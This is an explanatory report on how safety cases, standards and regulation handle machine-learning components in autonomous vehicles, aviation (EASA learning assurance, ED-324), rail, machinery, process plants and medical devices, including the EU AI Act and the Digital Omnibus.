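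Instead of prescribing methods, UL 4600 contains long lists of topics, called prompts, that the safety case has to address. One might be what the vehicle does when mud covers a sensor. Developers can omit a prompt that doesn't apply, but they should explain why. They can also use ISO 26262 for part of the work and include the results as evidence in the safety case.

Under UL 4600, the developers first assess the technical content themselves. An independent assessor then mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by one of the standard's principal contributors. The assessor may be an employee of the developer, but Philip Koopman, who helped to write UL 4600, encourages companies to use an outside firm, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety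 Standard*. A company that conforms receives no special certificate and doesn't have to publish its safety case or even announce that it conforms, so the public has little means of checking the result.

UL 4600 also covers safety performance indicators, which are measurements that test a claim while the vehicles are in use. For the claim that a detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, the indicator could be the number of pedestrians the car detected too late. If a fleet records 150 such cases in 100,000 encounters, the claim is false, even if nobody was hurt. The developers must then correct the detector or the argument. As with other field data, the count leaves out misses that nobody noticed.

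The third and current edition of UL 4600, from March 2023, added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Gatik, which makes deliveries for Walmart and other companies, has said publicly that it bases its safety case on UL 4600. A US bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require makers of self-driving trucks to have a safety case showing that their trucks are at least as safe as those without automated driving, according to UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes the standard and promotes its use.

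### The dispute over safety cases

Supporters of safety cases argue that developers can use them before anyone has agreed on the right methods for a new technology. Writing a safety case also makes assumptions explicit, such as the assumption that half of all drivers would brake anyway. If that assumption is wrong, the team can see which claims to revise.

A list of methods passes on experience to teams that might not have thought of a particular test, and it lets an assessor reject a project because a test is missing. It is harder to reject an argument that is complete but unconvincing, especially for an assessor who works for the developer. UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk, so two companies could choose limits that differ by a factor of a hundred and both conform.

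Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a more basic criticism in 2011. She argued that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest, a tendency called confirmation bias. She wants analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe. Her method for finding hazards, STPA, examines how commands from people and computers could lead to an accident even if no part fails. STPA can be used with a safety case, and an annex to ISO/PAS 8800 includes an example of it.

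The best-known example of what Leveson feared is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed a serious fire risk. An independent adviser had accepted their work.

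Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is partly a response to confirmation bias. It requires the team to look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false, such as those in the "doubt" column of the pedestrian table. The team must answer each one or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. Chen and colleagues list the five kinds of step that an argument may contain, which for the pedestrian detector could be:

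- Concretion makes a claim more specific: "good enough" becomes "misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians".
- Substitution replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one: performance on recordings stands in for performance on the street.
- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as the four sub-claims.
- Calculation derives the 1 in 1,000 limit from 3,000 encounters without a miss.
- Evidence incorporation links the test log to the claim it supports.

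Side claims justify the individual steps. One side claim for the substitution would be that the recordings come from the same type of camera. The aim is to reach a point where no credible new information would change the conclusion. That may be possible for a small network with a complete specification, but an unfamiliar pedestrian could change the conclusion about a detector used on city streets.

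The search for defeaters also depends on who does it. If the team didn't think of people pushing bicycles when it collected the pictures, it may not think of them now. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works for the self-driving company Wayve, acknowledge that confirmation bias and the handling of defeaters remain problems in Assurance 2.0. They propose dividing development into phases and examining six factors in each: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. This is again a list, but one of questions rather than methods, much like the prompts in UL 4600. It can make sure that someone has asked who labelled the pictures, but the team may still not notice that pictures of people pushing bicycles are missing.

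There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. The Nimrod safety case shows that an independent adviser can fail to catch a bad one, but not that a list of methods would have worked better. Prescriptive standards haven't been tested in controlled comparisons either. They have, however, been used for decades with conventional software, which is a good reason to keep their lists for the ordinary code around a neural network. That record is of little help for the network itself, where a safety argument is the better option.

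A safety argument would be easier to reject if the developer and assessor agreed on the limits before testing and recorded what would count as a failure. SMIRK's safety case gives two different limits for one of its requirements, and the system meets only the looser one. If the stricter limit had been fixed in advance, an assessor would have had a clear reason to reject the argument.

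## How do aviation authorities propose to approve learned components?

Aviation already has a way for a developer and an assessor to agree on limits before testing. When an aircraft contains something the rules don't cover, the authority and the manufacturer write down, for that project alone, what the manufacturer has to show. EASA, the European authority, calls this document a Certification Review Item, and the FAA, the US authority, calls it an issue paper. Neither authority has binding rules for machine learning yet. EASA has a long list of objectives it can cite in such a document, while the FAA has published principles and works out the details project by project.

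### Learning assurance

EASA set out its objectives in Issue 2 of its concept paper, published in March 2024. Development assurance, the planned work that keeps mistakes out of ordinary software, does not cover how a network learns, so EASA extends it with learning assurance. Learning assurance consists of planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that a team has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting component has to meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise (work nearly as well on new data as on the training data) and be robust (keep working in adverse conditions such as fog).

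This definition concerns errors in the learning process, not wrong outputs. A batch of mislabelled pictures is such an error, and the team has to correct it. A network that misses the runway in one picture out of 500 may still satisfy the definition if its requirements allow one miss in 100. Under DO-178C, by contrast, code that gives a wrong answer for a permitted input has a defect, however rarely that input occurs.

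### From a V to a W

EASA turns the V-model into a W by putting a learning cycle in the middle. The first half of the W ends when the trained network has passed its tests on the developers' computers. In the second half, engineers convert that network into software for the aircraft. They must then test it again because the conversion slightly changes the network. They strip out everything that only training needs, and they may round the weights to save memory.

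In EASA's drawing, existing methods apply above the dotted line, to the requirements at the top left and the system tests at the top right. The new objectives apply below the line. Ordinary parts of the system, such as the cockpit display, go through their own V-shaped development process at the same time.

The learning cycle applies to what EASA calls an AI/ML constituent, which consists of the network and the ordinary code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Most of the new objectives have an identifier, such as LM-04 for the fourth objective on learning management.

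### A runway detector goes through the W

One of EASA's use cases is a camera system from the company Daedalean that guides small aircraft to a hard runway in daylight and clear weather. The pilot selects a runway, and the display shows how far the aircraft is from the correct glide path. Suppose a manufacturer develops a similar system whose network marks the corners of the runway in each picture.

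1. Requirements. The display may be wrong by at most 0.1 degrees vertically, or about 5 metres of height at a distance of 3 kilometres. The camera mount and the attitude sensor may account for 0.03 degrees, which leaves 0.07 for the network. If each pixel covers 0.01 degrees, the network has to place the near end of the runway within 7 pixels. The team also defines the operational design domain (ODD), including conditions that matter only to the camera, such as blur from engine vibration.
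2. Data. The team collects, labels and splits the pictures, and keeps the test set independent.
3. Learning requirements (LM-01 to LM-04). Before training, the team records the network's design, the loss it will minimise and the performance it expects, for instance that 99% of pictures are within the 7-pixel limit. It also puts a number on how much worse the network may perform in operation.
4. Training (LM-05 to LM-07). The team keeps the training curves and shows that it can reproduce the result. If four training runs reach 99% and a fifth reaches 94%, the process is unreliable, even though the team could simply pick one of the good networks.
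5. Learning verification (LM-08 to LM-14). The team measures the performance on the test set. It adds sensor noise, fog and snow, and shows the network things outside the ODD, such as a straight stretch of motorway. It also checks whether small changes to the training data, such as a few wrong labels, lead to a very different network.
6. Implementation (IMP-01 to IMP-11). The team converts the network, repeats the tests on the aircraft's computer, and then connects the real camera. If rounding the weights changes the network's behaviour, the altered network has to go back through learning verification.
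7. Checking the checks (DM-08, LM-16 and IMP-12). The team confirms that it has tested every requirement and that the test data cover the whole ODD.

In step 3, the team also explains how the loss relates to the required performance. Suppose the loss is the average error in pixels. A network that is 3 pixels off in each of 100 pictures has an average error of 3, and so does one that is perfect in 97 pictures and 100 pixels off in the other three. The first stays within the 7-pixel limit in every picture, while the second exceeds it in 3% of them, by enough to put the guidance a full degree off. Training that minimises this loss does not favour the safer network.

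EASA warns that the team may need a new test set if it uses failures from step 5 to improve the network. For a camera on an aircraft, collecting a new set means more flights, so teams are strongly tempted to reuse the old one.

For step 7, EASA asks the team to evaluate performance for all pairs of ODD parameters, for instance low sun with a wet runway. As with the camera guard, testing pairs can miss a failure that occurs only under three conditions at once.

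### AI Levels and design assurance levels

EASA also classifies an application by how the work is divided between the AI and the person using it. Issue 2 covers Levels 1 and 2. A conference paper by EASA (2026) describes the scale as running from 0 to 3. For landing an aircraft, the levels could look like this:

| AI Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects or analyses information, without direct contact with the user or a link to decisions | Sorts recorded landings by airport |
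| 1A | Gives a person information | Shows the deviation from the glide path |
| 1B | Helps a person decide | Recommends breaking off the approach |
| 2A | Acts automatically under a person's direction | Flies the approach that the pilot selected |
| 2B | Decides and acts while a person supervises | Chooses whether to land or break off |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person as a safeguard | Lands a drone while a remote operator monitors it |
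| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | Lands a drone that nobody monitors |

The AI Level is largely independent of the design assurance level (DAL), which depends on the worst effect of a failure. The runway display is Level 1A because the pilot makes every decision and flies the aircraft. In clear weather the pilot can see when the guidance is wrong, so DAL C might be enough. In thick fog the pilot could follow wrong guidance into the ground, so the same display would need DAL A, although it would still be Level 1A.

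The two scales together determine which objectives apply. Some objectives apply only from Level 1B, 2A or 2B upward. The DAL determines whether the applicant may omit an objective, must meet it, or must also have it checked independently.

A low AI Level can make a system seem safer than it is, because safety at that level depends on a person noticing the system's errors. EASA's conference paper warns that operators may trust an AI system too much or too little, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". For example, a pilot who has followed correct guidance on 500 landings may look out of the window less carefully on the next one.

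### What EASA accepts at first

Issue 2 sets limits that EASA intends to revisit as it gains experience:

- No learned item at DAL A or B.
- Supervised learning, in which people label the training data, up to DAL C. Unsupervised learning, which has no labels, only at DAL D.
- No network that continues to learn in operation.
- No reduction of the assurance level for items within the AI/ML constituent.

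Aircraft designers can normally lower an item's level if an independent item protects against its failure, which resembles ASIL decomposition in cars. Under the last of EASA's limits, a manufacturer can't use a network in a DAL B function by adding a conventional backup and rating the network C.

If a team only partly meets the learning assurance or explainability objectives, EASA lets it reduce the remaining risk with a monitor that switches the network off and hands over to a traditional backup system. Such a monitor cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment.

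EASA justifies the ceiling by its limited experience and by the lack of accepted methods for some objectives at the highest levels. The statistics point the same way. For large aeroplanes, regulators associate each class of effect with a failure rate, and the zero-failure formula gives the hours needed to demonstrate it at 95% confidence:

| DAL | Worst effect | Failures per flight hour must stay below | Failure-free hours | Time with 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year |
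|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

Analysts don't normally assign these rates to software. But EASA wants the safety assessment to include the network's measured performance, so someone has to justify a rate for a learned component. Testing can provide much of the evidence at DAL C, but at DAL B it can do so only if a monitor or a second system reduces the performance required of the network.

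### Are the generalisation bounds tight enough to use?

LM-04 requires quantifiable generalisation bounds. The applicant has to give a limit ε on the gap between the error rates in development and in operation, and a small probability δ that the gap exceeds ε.

Bounds that depend on network size are too loose for a camera system, as the calculation for the taxiing airliner's pedestrian detector showed. EASA acknowledges this problem for large networks and hoped MLEAP would produce better methods, but the project's results for deep networks were inconclusive.

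The alternative is to calculate the bound from test data. If a team compares k finished networks on the same n independent test cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives

n ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²).

A team testing one network needs 18,444 cases to bound the gap between the test result and the true error rate to one percentage point, with at most a 5% probability (δ) that the gap is larger. If the team picks the best of 20 networks, it needs 33,423 cases. This bound is tight enough to use for error rates of a few percent, provided the team counts each landing, rather than each picture, as one case.

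Bounds computed from test data don't fit EASA's sequence well. LM-04 belongs to the planning before training, when the team has no network to test. Under LM-14, the team then verifies the bound using the test set. If the bound came from that same test set, the check is circular unless the team uses a second one. The objectives seem to have been written for bounds that researchers can't yet derive from theory for large networks.

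Both kinds of bound also assume that the data in operation resemble the data in the sample. If the team collected all its landings in northern Europe, the bound does not hold for an aircraft flown in Arizona. EASA therefore also requires monitoring of whether the system is inside its ODD.

EASA considers formal proof promising for LM-13, the robustness objective, but notes that current methods appear limited to local evaluations, such as small changes to one picture. Developers still depend on test flights or simulated pictures for fog and snow.

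### The industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983

EASA's objectives state what an applicant should achieve, and the aircraft industry is writing a standard on how to achieve it. The joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International has been working on the standard since publishing its gap analysis in 2021. EUROCAE will call it ED-324, and SAE International will call it ARP6983.

The draft's basic unit is the machine learning constituent, a bounded set of one or more models plus the data processing they need. SAE International & EUROCAE describe it as either containing several software and hardware items or forming one part of a single item. In both cases, the new process covers the constituent, and the existing standards for systems, software and hardware continue to apply around it. The runway display's graphics code, for example, would stay under DO-178C.

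The first issue covers only supervised learning that finishes before the system goes into use. It doesn't cover human factors or information security. The team begins with the usual hazard assessment and can't use the standard if the result is stricter than DAL C.

The draft standard and EASA's Issue 2 agree on aircraft but not on air traffic control. In Europe, air traffic control software has its own assurance levels (SWAL), which run from 1, the strictest, to 4. The draft allows learned components at SWAL 2, 3 and 4, whereas Issue 2 excludes them from SWAL 1 and 2. A SWAL 2 tool for spacing aircraft on approach could therefore meet the draft standard and still be ineligible for approval under EASA's guidance.

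The committee's slides state that a deployed model is software and is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. They also describe machine learning safety in terms of performance thresholds and accepted errors. These statements are compatible if "correct" means that the network stays within its permitted error rate. But a pilot who hears that the runway detector is correct may not realise that it can be wrong on one landing in 100.

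SAE International's first ballot closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments, some of which probably only corrected wording. A public consultation, announced in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), ran from 1 August to mid-September. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June.

ED-324 missed that date. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's page for the committee responsible, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and use cases are targeted for 30 June 2027. Even if the standard appears on time, its first users will have no worked examples for about six months.

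### European rulemaking up to the end of 2026

The concept paper is guidance, and EASA is turning it into rules in two steps. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the EU's AI Act. It sets out a general framework for systems that assist people (Level 1) or cooperate with them (Level 2). A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

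Public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, EASA's rulemaking system listed the proposal as awaiting responses to those comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Until EASA adopts the rules, applicants have only the concept paper and whatever terms they agree on for their own project.

On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (programs that reason with explicit rules and facts) and Level 3, in which the human user may be remote or absent. It is the last concept paper in EASA's current roadmap.

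This widens the scope before anyone has settled the narrower case. The industry committee's document on reinforcement learning is only a gap analysis, due in mid-2027. Proposed Issue 03 is useful to manufacturers as an early sign of what EASA may ask for, but it is not an offer to approve unsupervised landings.

### The FAA starts from applications

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* contains guiding principles instead of numbered objectives. The FAA wants to introduce AI in small steps, begin where a failure would do little harm, and use the experience to decide what to require next. It treats frozen networks separately from those that keep learning, and it prefers to use industry standards where they exist. For a particular aircraft, an FAA issue paper sets out what the applicant has to show.

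Starting from applications keeps requirements close to real problems. An FAA engineer approving a runway display for small aircraft can ask how it performs in low sun and on wet asphalt, without deciding what a generalisation bound should look like for every network. But issue papers are usually confidential, so a second manufacturer can't see what the first one had to show, and outside researchers can't tell whether it was enough.

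The two authorities are closer than their documents suggest. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that, according to EASA's AI programme manager, the agency also works on individual projects, including special conditions for large aeroplanes. Both authorities advise the committee behind ED-324/ARP6983. SAE International's *SAE Update* (2024) reports that in early 2024 the committee's members mapped EASA's objectives to those in the draft and discussed how to harmonise the European and American approaches. If both authorities accept the finished standard, a manufacturer could prepare one body of evidence for Europe and the United States.

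### Are the objectives too vague or too heavy?

An applicant, especially a small company that makes a display for private aircraft, could reasonably complain about the amount of work. EASA's Issue 2 is 283 pages long. For the runway display, it adds up to 28 objectives on learning and implementation to the 62 that DO-178C sets for the ordinary code at DAL C. Other objectives have little to do with whether the aircraft lands safely, such as setting up an ethics review board and analysing the environmental impact, including whether the AI uses more energy than a conventional system.

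Many of these requirements add little work. If the system has no effect on fairness, for example, a short record of that finding is enough. The learning objectives mostly cover steps a careful team would take anyway, such as keeping a separate test set and checking the network again after conversion.

EASA lets applicants set the acceptable levels of performance, stability and robustness, because these depend on the use. That is reasonable for a general document, but the objective is vague enough that two manufacturers of runway displays could choose limits of 1% and 5% and both meet it. EASA also asks applicants to judge whether they have covered the learning objectives sufficiently, without defining "sufficiently".

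The measurement EASA proposes for LM-08 can't detect a network that has memorised its training data. EASA would measure a network's bias by the mean of its error on the training data, and its variance by the statistical variance of that same error. In statistics, high variance means that a different training set would have produced a very different network. A network that memorises its training pictures makes no errors on them, whichever pictures it gets. Both of EASA's numbers would then be zero, the best possible result, even though the network may fail at the first unfamiliar runway. The test set would expose this problem under LM-09, so the mistake need not be dangerous, but LM-08 adds no protection here.

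EASA admits that current technology may not be ready for some of its objectives. Until the technology is ready, the Certification Review Item is the best place to specify what the concept paper leaves open. Before the first test flight, the item for the runway display could set the 7-pixel limit, the number of landings in the test set and the number of failures permitted.

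## What do rail, machinery, process plant and medical rules require, and how does EU law bind them?

Developers of trains, machines, chemical plants and medical devices have nothing comparable to EASA's detailed objectives for neural networks in aircraft. They start from software standards that barely mention machine learning. In the European Union, the AI Act adds legal requirements, which apply through a different legal mechanism in each sector.

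| Sector | Standard | Scale | Treatment of learned components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | EN 50716, successor to EN 50128 | Basic integrity, then SIL 1 to 4 | An annex on the challenges of AI |
| Machinery | ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 | Performance level a to e, SIL 1 to 3 | No method for assessing them |
| Process plant | IEC 61511 | SIL 1 to 4 | A condition that the system does not use AI |
| Medical devices | IEC 62304 | Class A to C | No specific requirements |

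### Driverless trains and the safe.trAIn project

EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 as the rail software standard in 2023. Like IEC 61508, both standards prescribe stricter software methods at higher SILs. EN 50128 mentioned AI only as a technique for correcting faults. EN 50716 discusses AI in an annex, but only in abstract terms, according to *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (2025), by Zeller and Schnitzer of Siemens.

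The most demanding use is obstacle detection on a train without any staff on board. Fraunhofer IKS's *safe train ai as train conductor on regional railways* explains that rail engineers call this Grade of Automation 4, and that a control centre can still intervene. A train travelling at 120 km/h (33.3 metres per second) and braking at 0.7 metres per second squared needs

33.3² / (2 × 0.7) ≈ 790 metres

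to stop. At that distance, a person half a metre wide covers about two pixels in a picture that is 3,840 pixels wide and shows a 60-degree view. A telephoto lens makes the person larger, but it may not show the track around a bend.

The system must also identify which track the train is on, because someone waiting on a platform is not an obstacle. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) lists this and the longer distances as differences from road traffic. It proposes redundant detection channels for driverless freight trains and assumes that they fail independently, but shared training data can undermine that assumption.

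The German research project safe.trAIn developed a safety argument for a driverless regional train. Slides by safe.trAIn (2025) give the perception system two safety objectives, protecting people on the track and protecting passengers. The argument starts from a list of AI safety concerns, which are problems specific to AI that could make the train less safe. For each concern, the team works through these steps:

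1. It breaks the concern down into goals for this particular train. "Lack of robustness" leads to goals for fog and heavy rain, which wouldn't matter for a vehicle inside a factory.
2. It turns each goal into a requirement that someone can check, usually with a threshold.
3. It chooses a method for checking the requirement and a stage of development at which to apply it.
4. It adds the results to the safety case.

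Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that the thresholds depend on expert judgement, because the team can't always determine how much one concern affects the safety of the whole train. They report that existing methods can deal with many concerns, including wrong labels, poorly split data and overfitting (memorising the training data). But the project could not show that it had dealt with these:

- Synthetic data. Researchers can measure how simulated pictures differ from real ones, but Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that shows the problem to be sufficiently under control.
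- Rare and difficult scenes. The team needs a way to find them within the operational design domain (ODD), and a reliable way to detect scenes in operation that the training data didn't cover.
- Uncertainty. The project didn't address this concern.

The gap between synthetic data and real conditions is serious. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) lists synthetic data among the especially critical concerns for the network that finds the track. According to DIN's *safe train*, the project validated its driverless system in a virtual test field. Good results there are weak evidence of how the system would perform on a real railway.

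A slower train without passengers is a better starting point. Digitale Schiene Deutschland describes AutomatedTrain, a project to equip two prototype trains for driverless shunting and stabling at up to 40 km/h. With the same braking, the train stops within 88 metres. A person at that distance is about 20 pixels wide in the camera image and so much easier to detect, though the train could still kill someone on the track.

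During safe.trAIn, the German engineering association VDE started work on specifications for terminology and for describing the ODD. These should help developers compare their work, but an assessor also needs to know how many people a detector is allowed to miss.

### Person detection near robots

Under ISO 13849, a machine builder derives the performance level from the arrangement of the components, their failure rates, the share of faults that self-tests detect, and the protection against shared failures. The builder must also develop the software using a V-model. None of this measures how often a fully working camera network misses a kneeling operator. The 2021 technical report ISO/TR 22100-5 discusses machine learning in machinery but excludes safety-related sensors.

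The usual test for a presence sensor doesn't work for a camera network either. A tester checks a light curtain with a rod of specified thickness. If a 30-millimetre rod interrupts the beams everywhere, a thicker arm will too, regardless of clothing. A camera network that detects a dummy in a reflective vest may still miss a person in a dark coat, so no single test object can represent all operators.

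Errors in distance estimates are easier to handle than missed detections. Some robots work without a fence and slow down or stop as people approach. If the network may place people up to 0.3 metres too far away, the builder can increase the robot cell's separation distance from 0.8 to 1.1 metres. Extra distance can't compensate for the network failing to detect a person.

### AI that advises plant operators

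IEC 61511 covers the shutdown systems of process plants. Because the standard sets a condition against AI, plant operators mostly use AI outside these systems, for example to predict pump failures or recommend temperatures. A person or a conventional controller then decides what to do, and a separate shutdown system acts if the plant becomes dangerous.

The AI can still affect safety despite this separation. Suppose a reactor overheats once in 10 years and the shutdown system fails in 1 of 200 such events, which is within SIL 2. An accident then occurs about once in 2,000 years. If an AI program saves energy by running the reactor closer to its temperature limit, the reactor may overheat every year. The shutdown system still meets SIL 2, but an accident now occurs about once in 200 years.

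Engineers can catch this by comparing how often the shutdown system has to act with the rate they assumed in the hazard analysis. The AI could also make the plant safer by warning operators before the reactor overheats. But IEC 61511 limits the risk reduction a company may claim for an ordinary control system to a factor of 10, so such warnings can't replace a SIL 2 shutdown system.

### Why medicine relies on clinical evidence

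IEC 62304 sorts medical software by the harm a failure could cause: no injury in class A, non-serious injury in class B, and serious injury or death in class C. Developers may take safeguards outside the software into account, but they have to assume that the software itself will fail. The standard therefore has no target failure rate. The class determines how much development work they have to document. For example, only class C requires a detailed design of every software unit.

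As in aviation, a detailed design of a neural network describes the arithmetic but doesn't explain the weights. Medical regulators can rely on evidence from patients instead. Suppose a program examines brain scans and moves those with signs of bleeding to the top of the radiologist's list. Both the program and the radiologist will sometimes be wrong. Regulators can judge the program by whether patients do better when doctors use it, counting both the strokes treated earlier and the cases treated later. A robot guard has no medical benefit to weigh against the people it fails to detect.

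For example, a clinical study might include 10,000 scans, 500 of them with bleeding. If the program flags 475 of those 500, it finds 95%, and the true share probably lies between 93% and 97%. If it also flags 950 of the 9,500 scans without bleeding, one in three flagged scans shows bleeding. In a hospital where only 1% of scans show bleeding, the same program would be correct for only one in 11 flagged scans, and the radiologists there might start to ignore it.

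The difficulty is therefore showing that a study's results apply to other hospitals, with different patients, scanners and routines. Developers also want to improve their networks after approval, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can agree to planned changes in advance.

### How the AI Act reaches these products

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product requires a third-party conformity assessment. The third party is usually an organisation called a notified body. Software that helps diagnose disease often meets both conditions, because EU medical device law requires a notified body to assess most of it.

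The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I. For products in Section B, lawmakers have to bring those requirements in through the sector's own legislation.

| Product | Route | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, lifts and toys | Section A, direct | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Section B, additions to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
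| Road vehicles, trains and aircraft | Section B, later rules for each sector | Depends on those rules |

When the European Commission writes new rules for aircraft, for example, it must take the AI Act's requirements into account. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's proposed response to this duty. A duty to take the requirements into account leaves more discretion than applying them directly, so a driverless train and a medical scanner could end up with different obligations.

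Annex I doesn't list chemical plants, but a plant component may still fall under a listed law, such as the one on pressure equipment. Annex III covers safety components used in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The official reason was that standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

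It also moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation through delegated acts, which are laws it can adopt under powers that Parliament and the member states have given it. These acts must reflect the AI Act's rules and apply by 2 August 2028.

Moving only machinery out of Section A was a compromise. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, reports that the European Parliament wanted to exempt all regulated product sectors from the Act, arguing that a second layer of rules would duplicate work. Medical devices stay in Section A, but by 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify which of the Act's duties it will limit because other product laws already give equivalent protection.

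The European Trade Union Confederation objects to the move in Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, warning that workers may lack AI-specific protection until August 2028. Its example is a forklift whose AI should brake for a person but fails to recognise one. But the same law postponed the Act's own rules for products to that date, so forklifts would have faced the delay even without the move. The stronger objection is that nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will transfer the requirements.

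The Confederation also fears a narrower definition of "safety component". The Omnibus definition excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or user assistance. It includes any component meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and any whose failure would endanger people. An emergency brake on a forklift clearly qualifies, regardless of how its maker labels it. Machinery is less certain to meet the second condition, a third-party assessment.

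### What counts as self-evolving behaviour?

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, it requires third-party assessment for six categories of product, two of which are safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in.

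The regulation also sets requirements for control systems with self-evolving behaviour or logic that are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy:

- They must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- They must allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the data must be kept for a year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

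The risk assessment must cover hazards that may arise as the behaviour evolves in the way the manufacturer intended. The regulation also forbids changes to settings or rules that could create a hazardous situation, including changes made during a learning phase.

The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a company that sells certification services, argues that the term covers models that stop learning before use, because their behaviour evolved during training. On this reading, the robot cell's camera guard needs a third-party assessment even though its weights are frozen.

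The wording better fits a narrower reading that excludes frozen networks. The manufacturer has to foresee the "intended evolution" when selling the machine, which sounds like a change that happens after the sale, and a frozen network's weights don't change. But the purpose of the list supports Intertek's reading. The Commission can put a type of machinery in the compulsory group because standards are missing or risk assessment methods are uncertain, and both reasons apply to a frozen network.

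The answer may make little practical difference to the camera guard at first. Devices that detect people are on a second list, and their manufacturers may assess them without a notified body only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. No such standard covers a neural network that detects people, so the manufacturer will probably need a notified body either way. The dispute matters more for the record-keeping rule, which could help investigators find out why the forklift didn't brake.

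### What a harmonised standard does

EU product laws set broad requirements. For example, errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. The Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI to write technical standards that spell out these requirements. If it accepts a standard and publishes the reference in the EU's Official Journal, products that comply with the standard are presumed to meet the requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity").

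For example, a machine builder can show that a control system is reliable enough by following the listed European version of ISO 13849. An authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong. The builder may use another method, but then has to prove that it meets the law. The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers, so ISO 13849 provides none for the quality of a training dataset.

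The main international documents on AI in safety functions don't provide it either. TS 22440, for instance, would first have to become a European standard, and the Commission would have to publish a reference to it.

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards for the AI Act. The Commission originally asked for them by April 2025, but the committee missed that date. In October 2025, prEN 18286, on quality management, became the first draft standard to go out for public comment. Other planned subjects include risk management, datasets, bias, accuracy and cybersecurity. Caroli wrote in May 2026 that the standards for high-risk systems were still unfinished.

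These standards will matter for machinery even though it has left Section A. Until the Commission lists AI standards under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those listed under the AI Act to show that they meet the machinery requirements for high-risk AI. The trade unions point out that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create one. If the delegated act leaves out a requirement, following a JTC 21 standard on that subject will be voluntary.

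### The robot guard under both sets of rules

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell the camera guard in the EU in late 2028 and the Commission has transferred the AI Act's requirements in full. The guard has to meet SIL 2. The manufacturer would need the following evidence:

| Subject | Machinery law and standards | Requirements from the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Injuries from the arm | Injuries and harm to fundamental rights |
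| Technical documentation | Design, tests and calculations | The same, plus training methods and data |
| Protection against tampering | Required | Required |
| Records of decisions | One year, if the guard counts as self-evolving | Automatic logs |
| Stopping time | Measured, at most 0.5 seconds | No specific limit |
| Wear of the contactors | Calculated | No specific method |
| Training data and labels | No method | Quality criteria |
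| Differences between groups of people | No specific check | Examination for bias |
| Dangerous failures | Fewer than 10⁻⁶ per hour | No numerical limit |

The first four rows overlap, and the manufacturer can often produce one file that satisfies both columns. The AI Act encourages this by letting companies integrate its risk and quality management into existing procedures. The other rows show why neither set of rules is enough alone. A machine can fail to stop because its contactors have welded shut, which good training data can't prevent, or because the network didn't detect the operator, even if the contactors are reliable.

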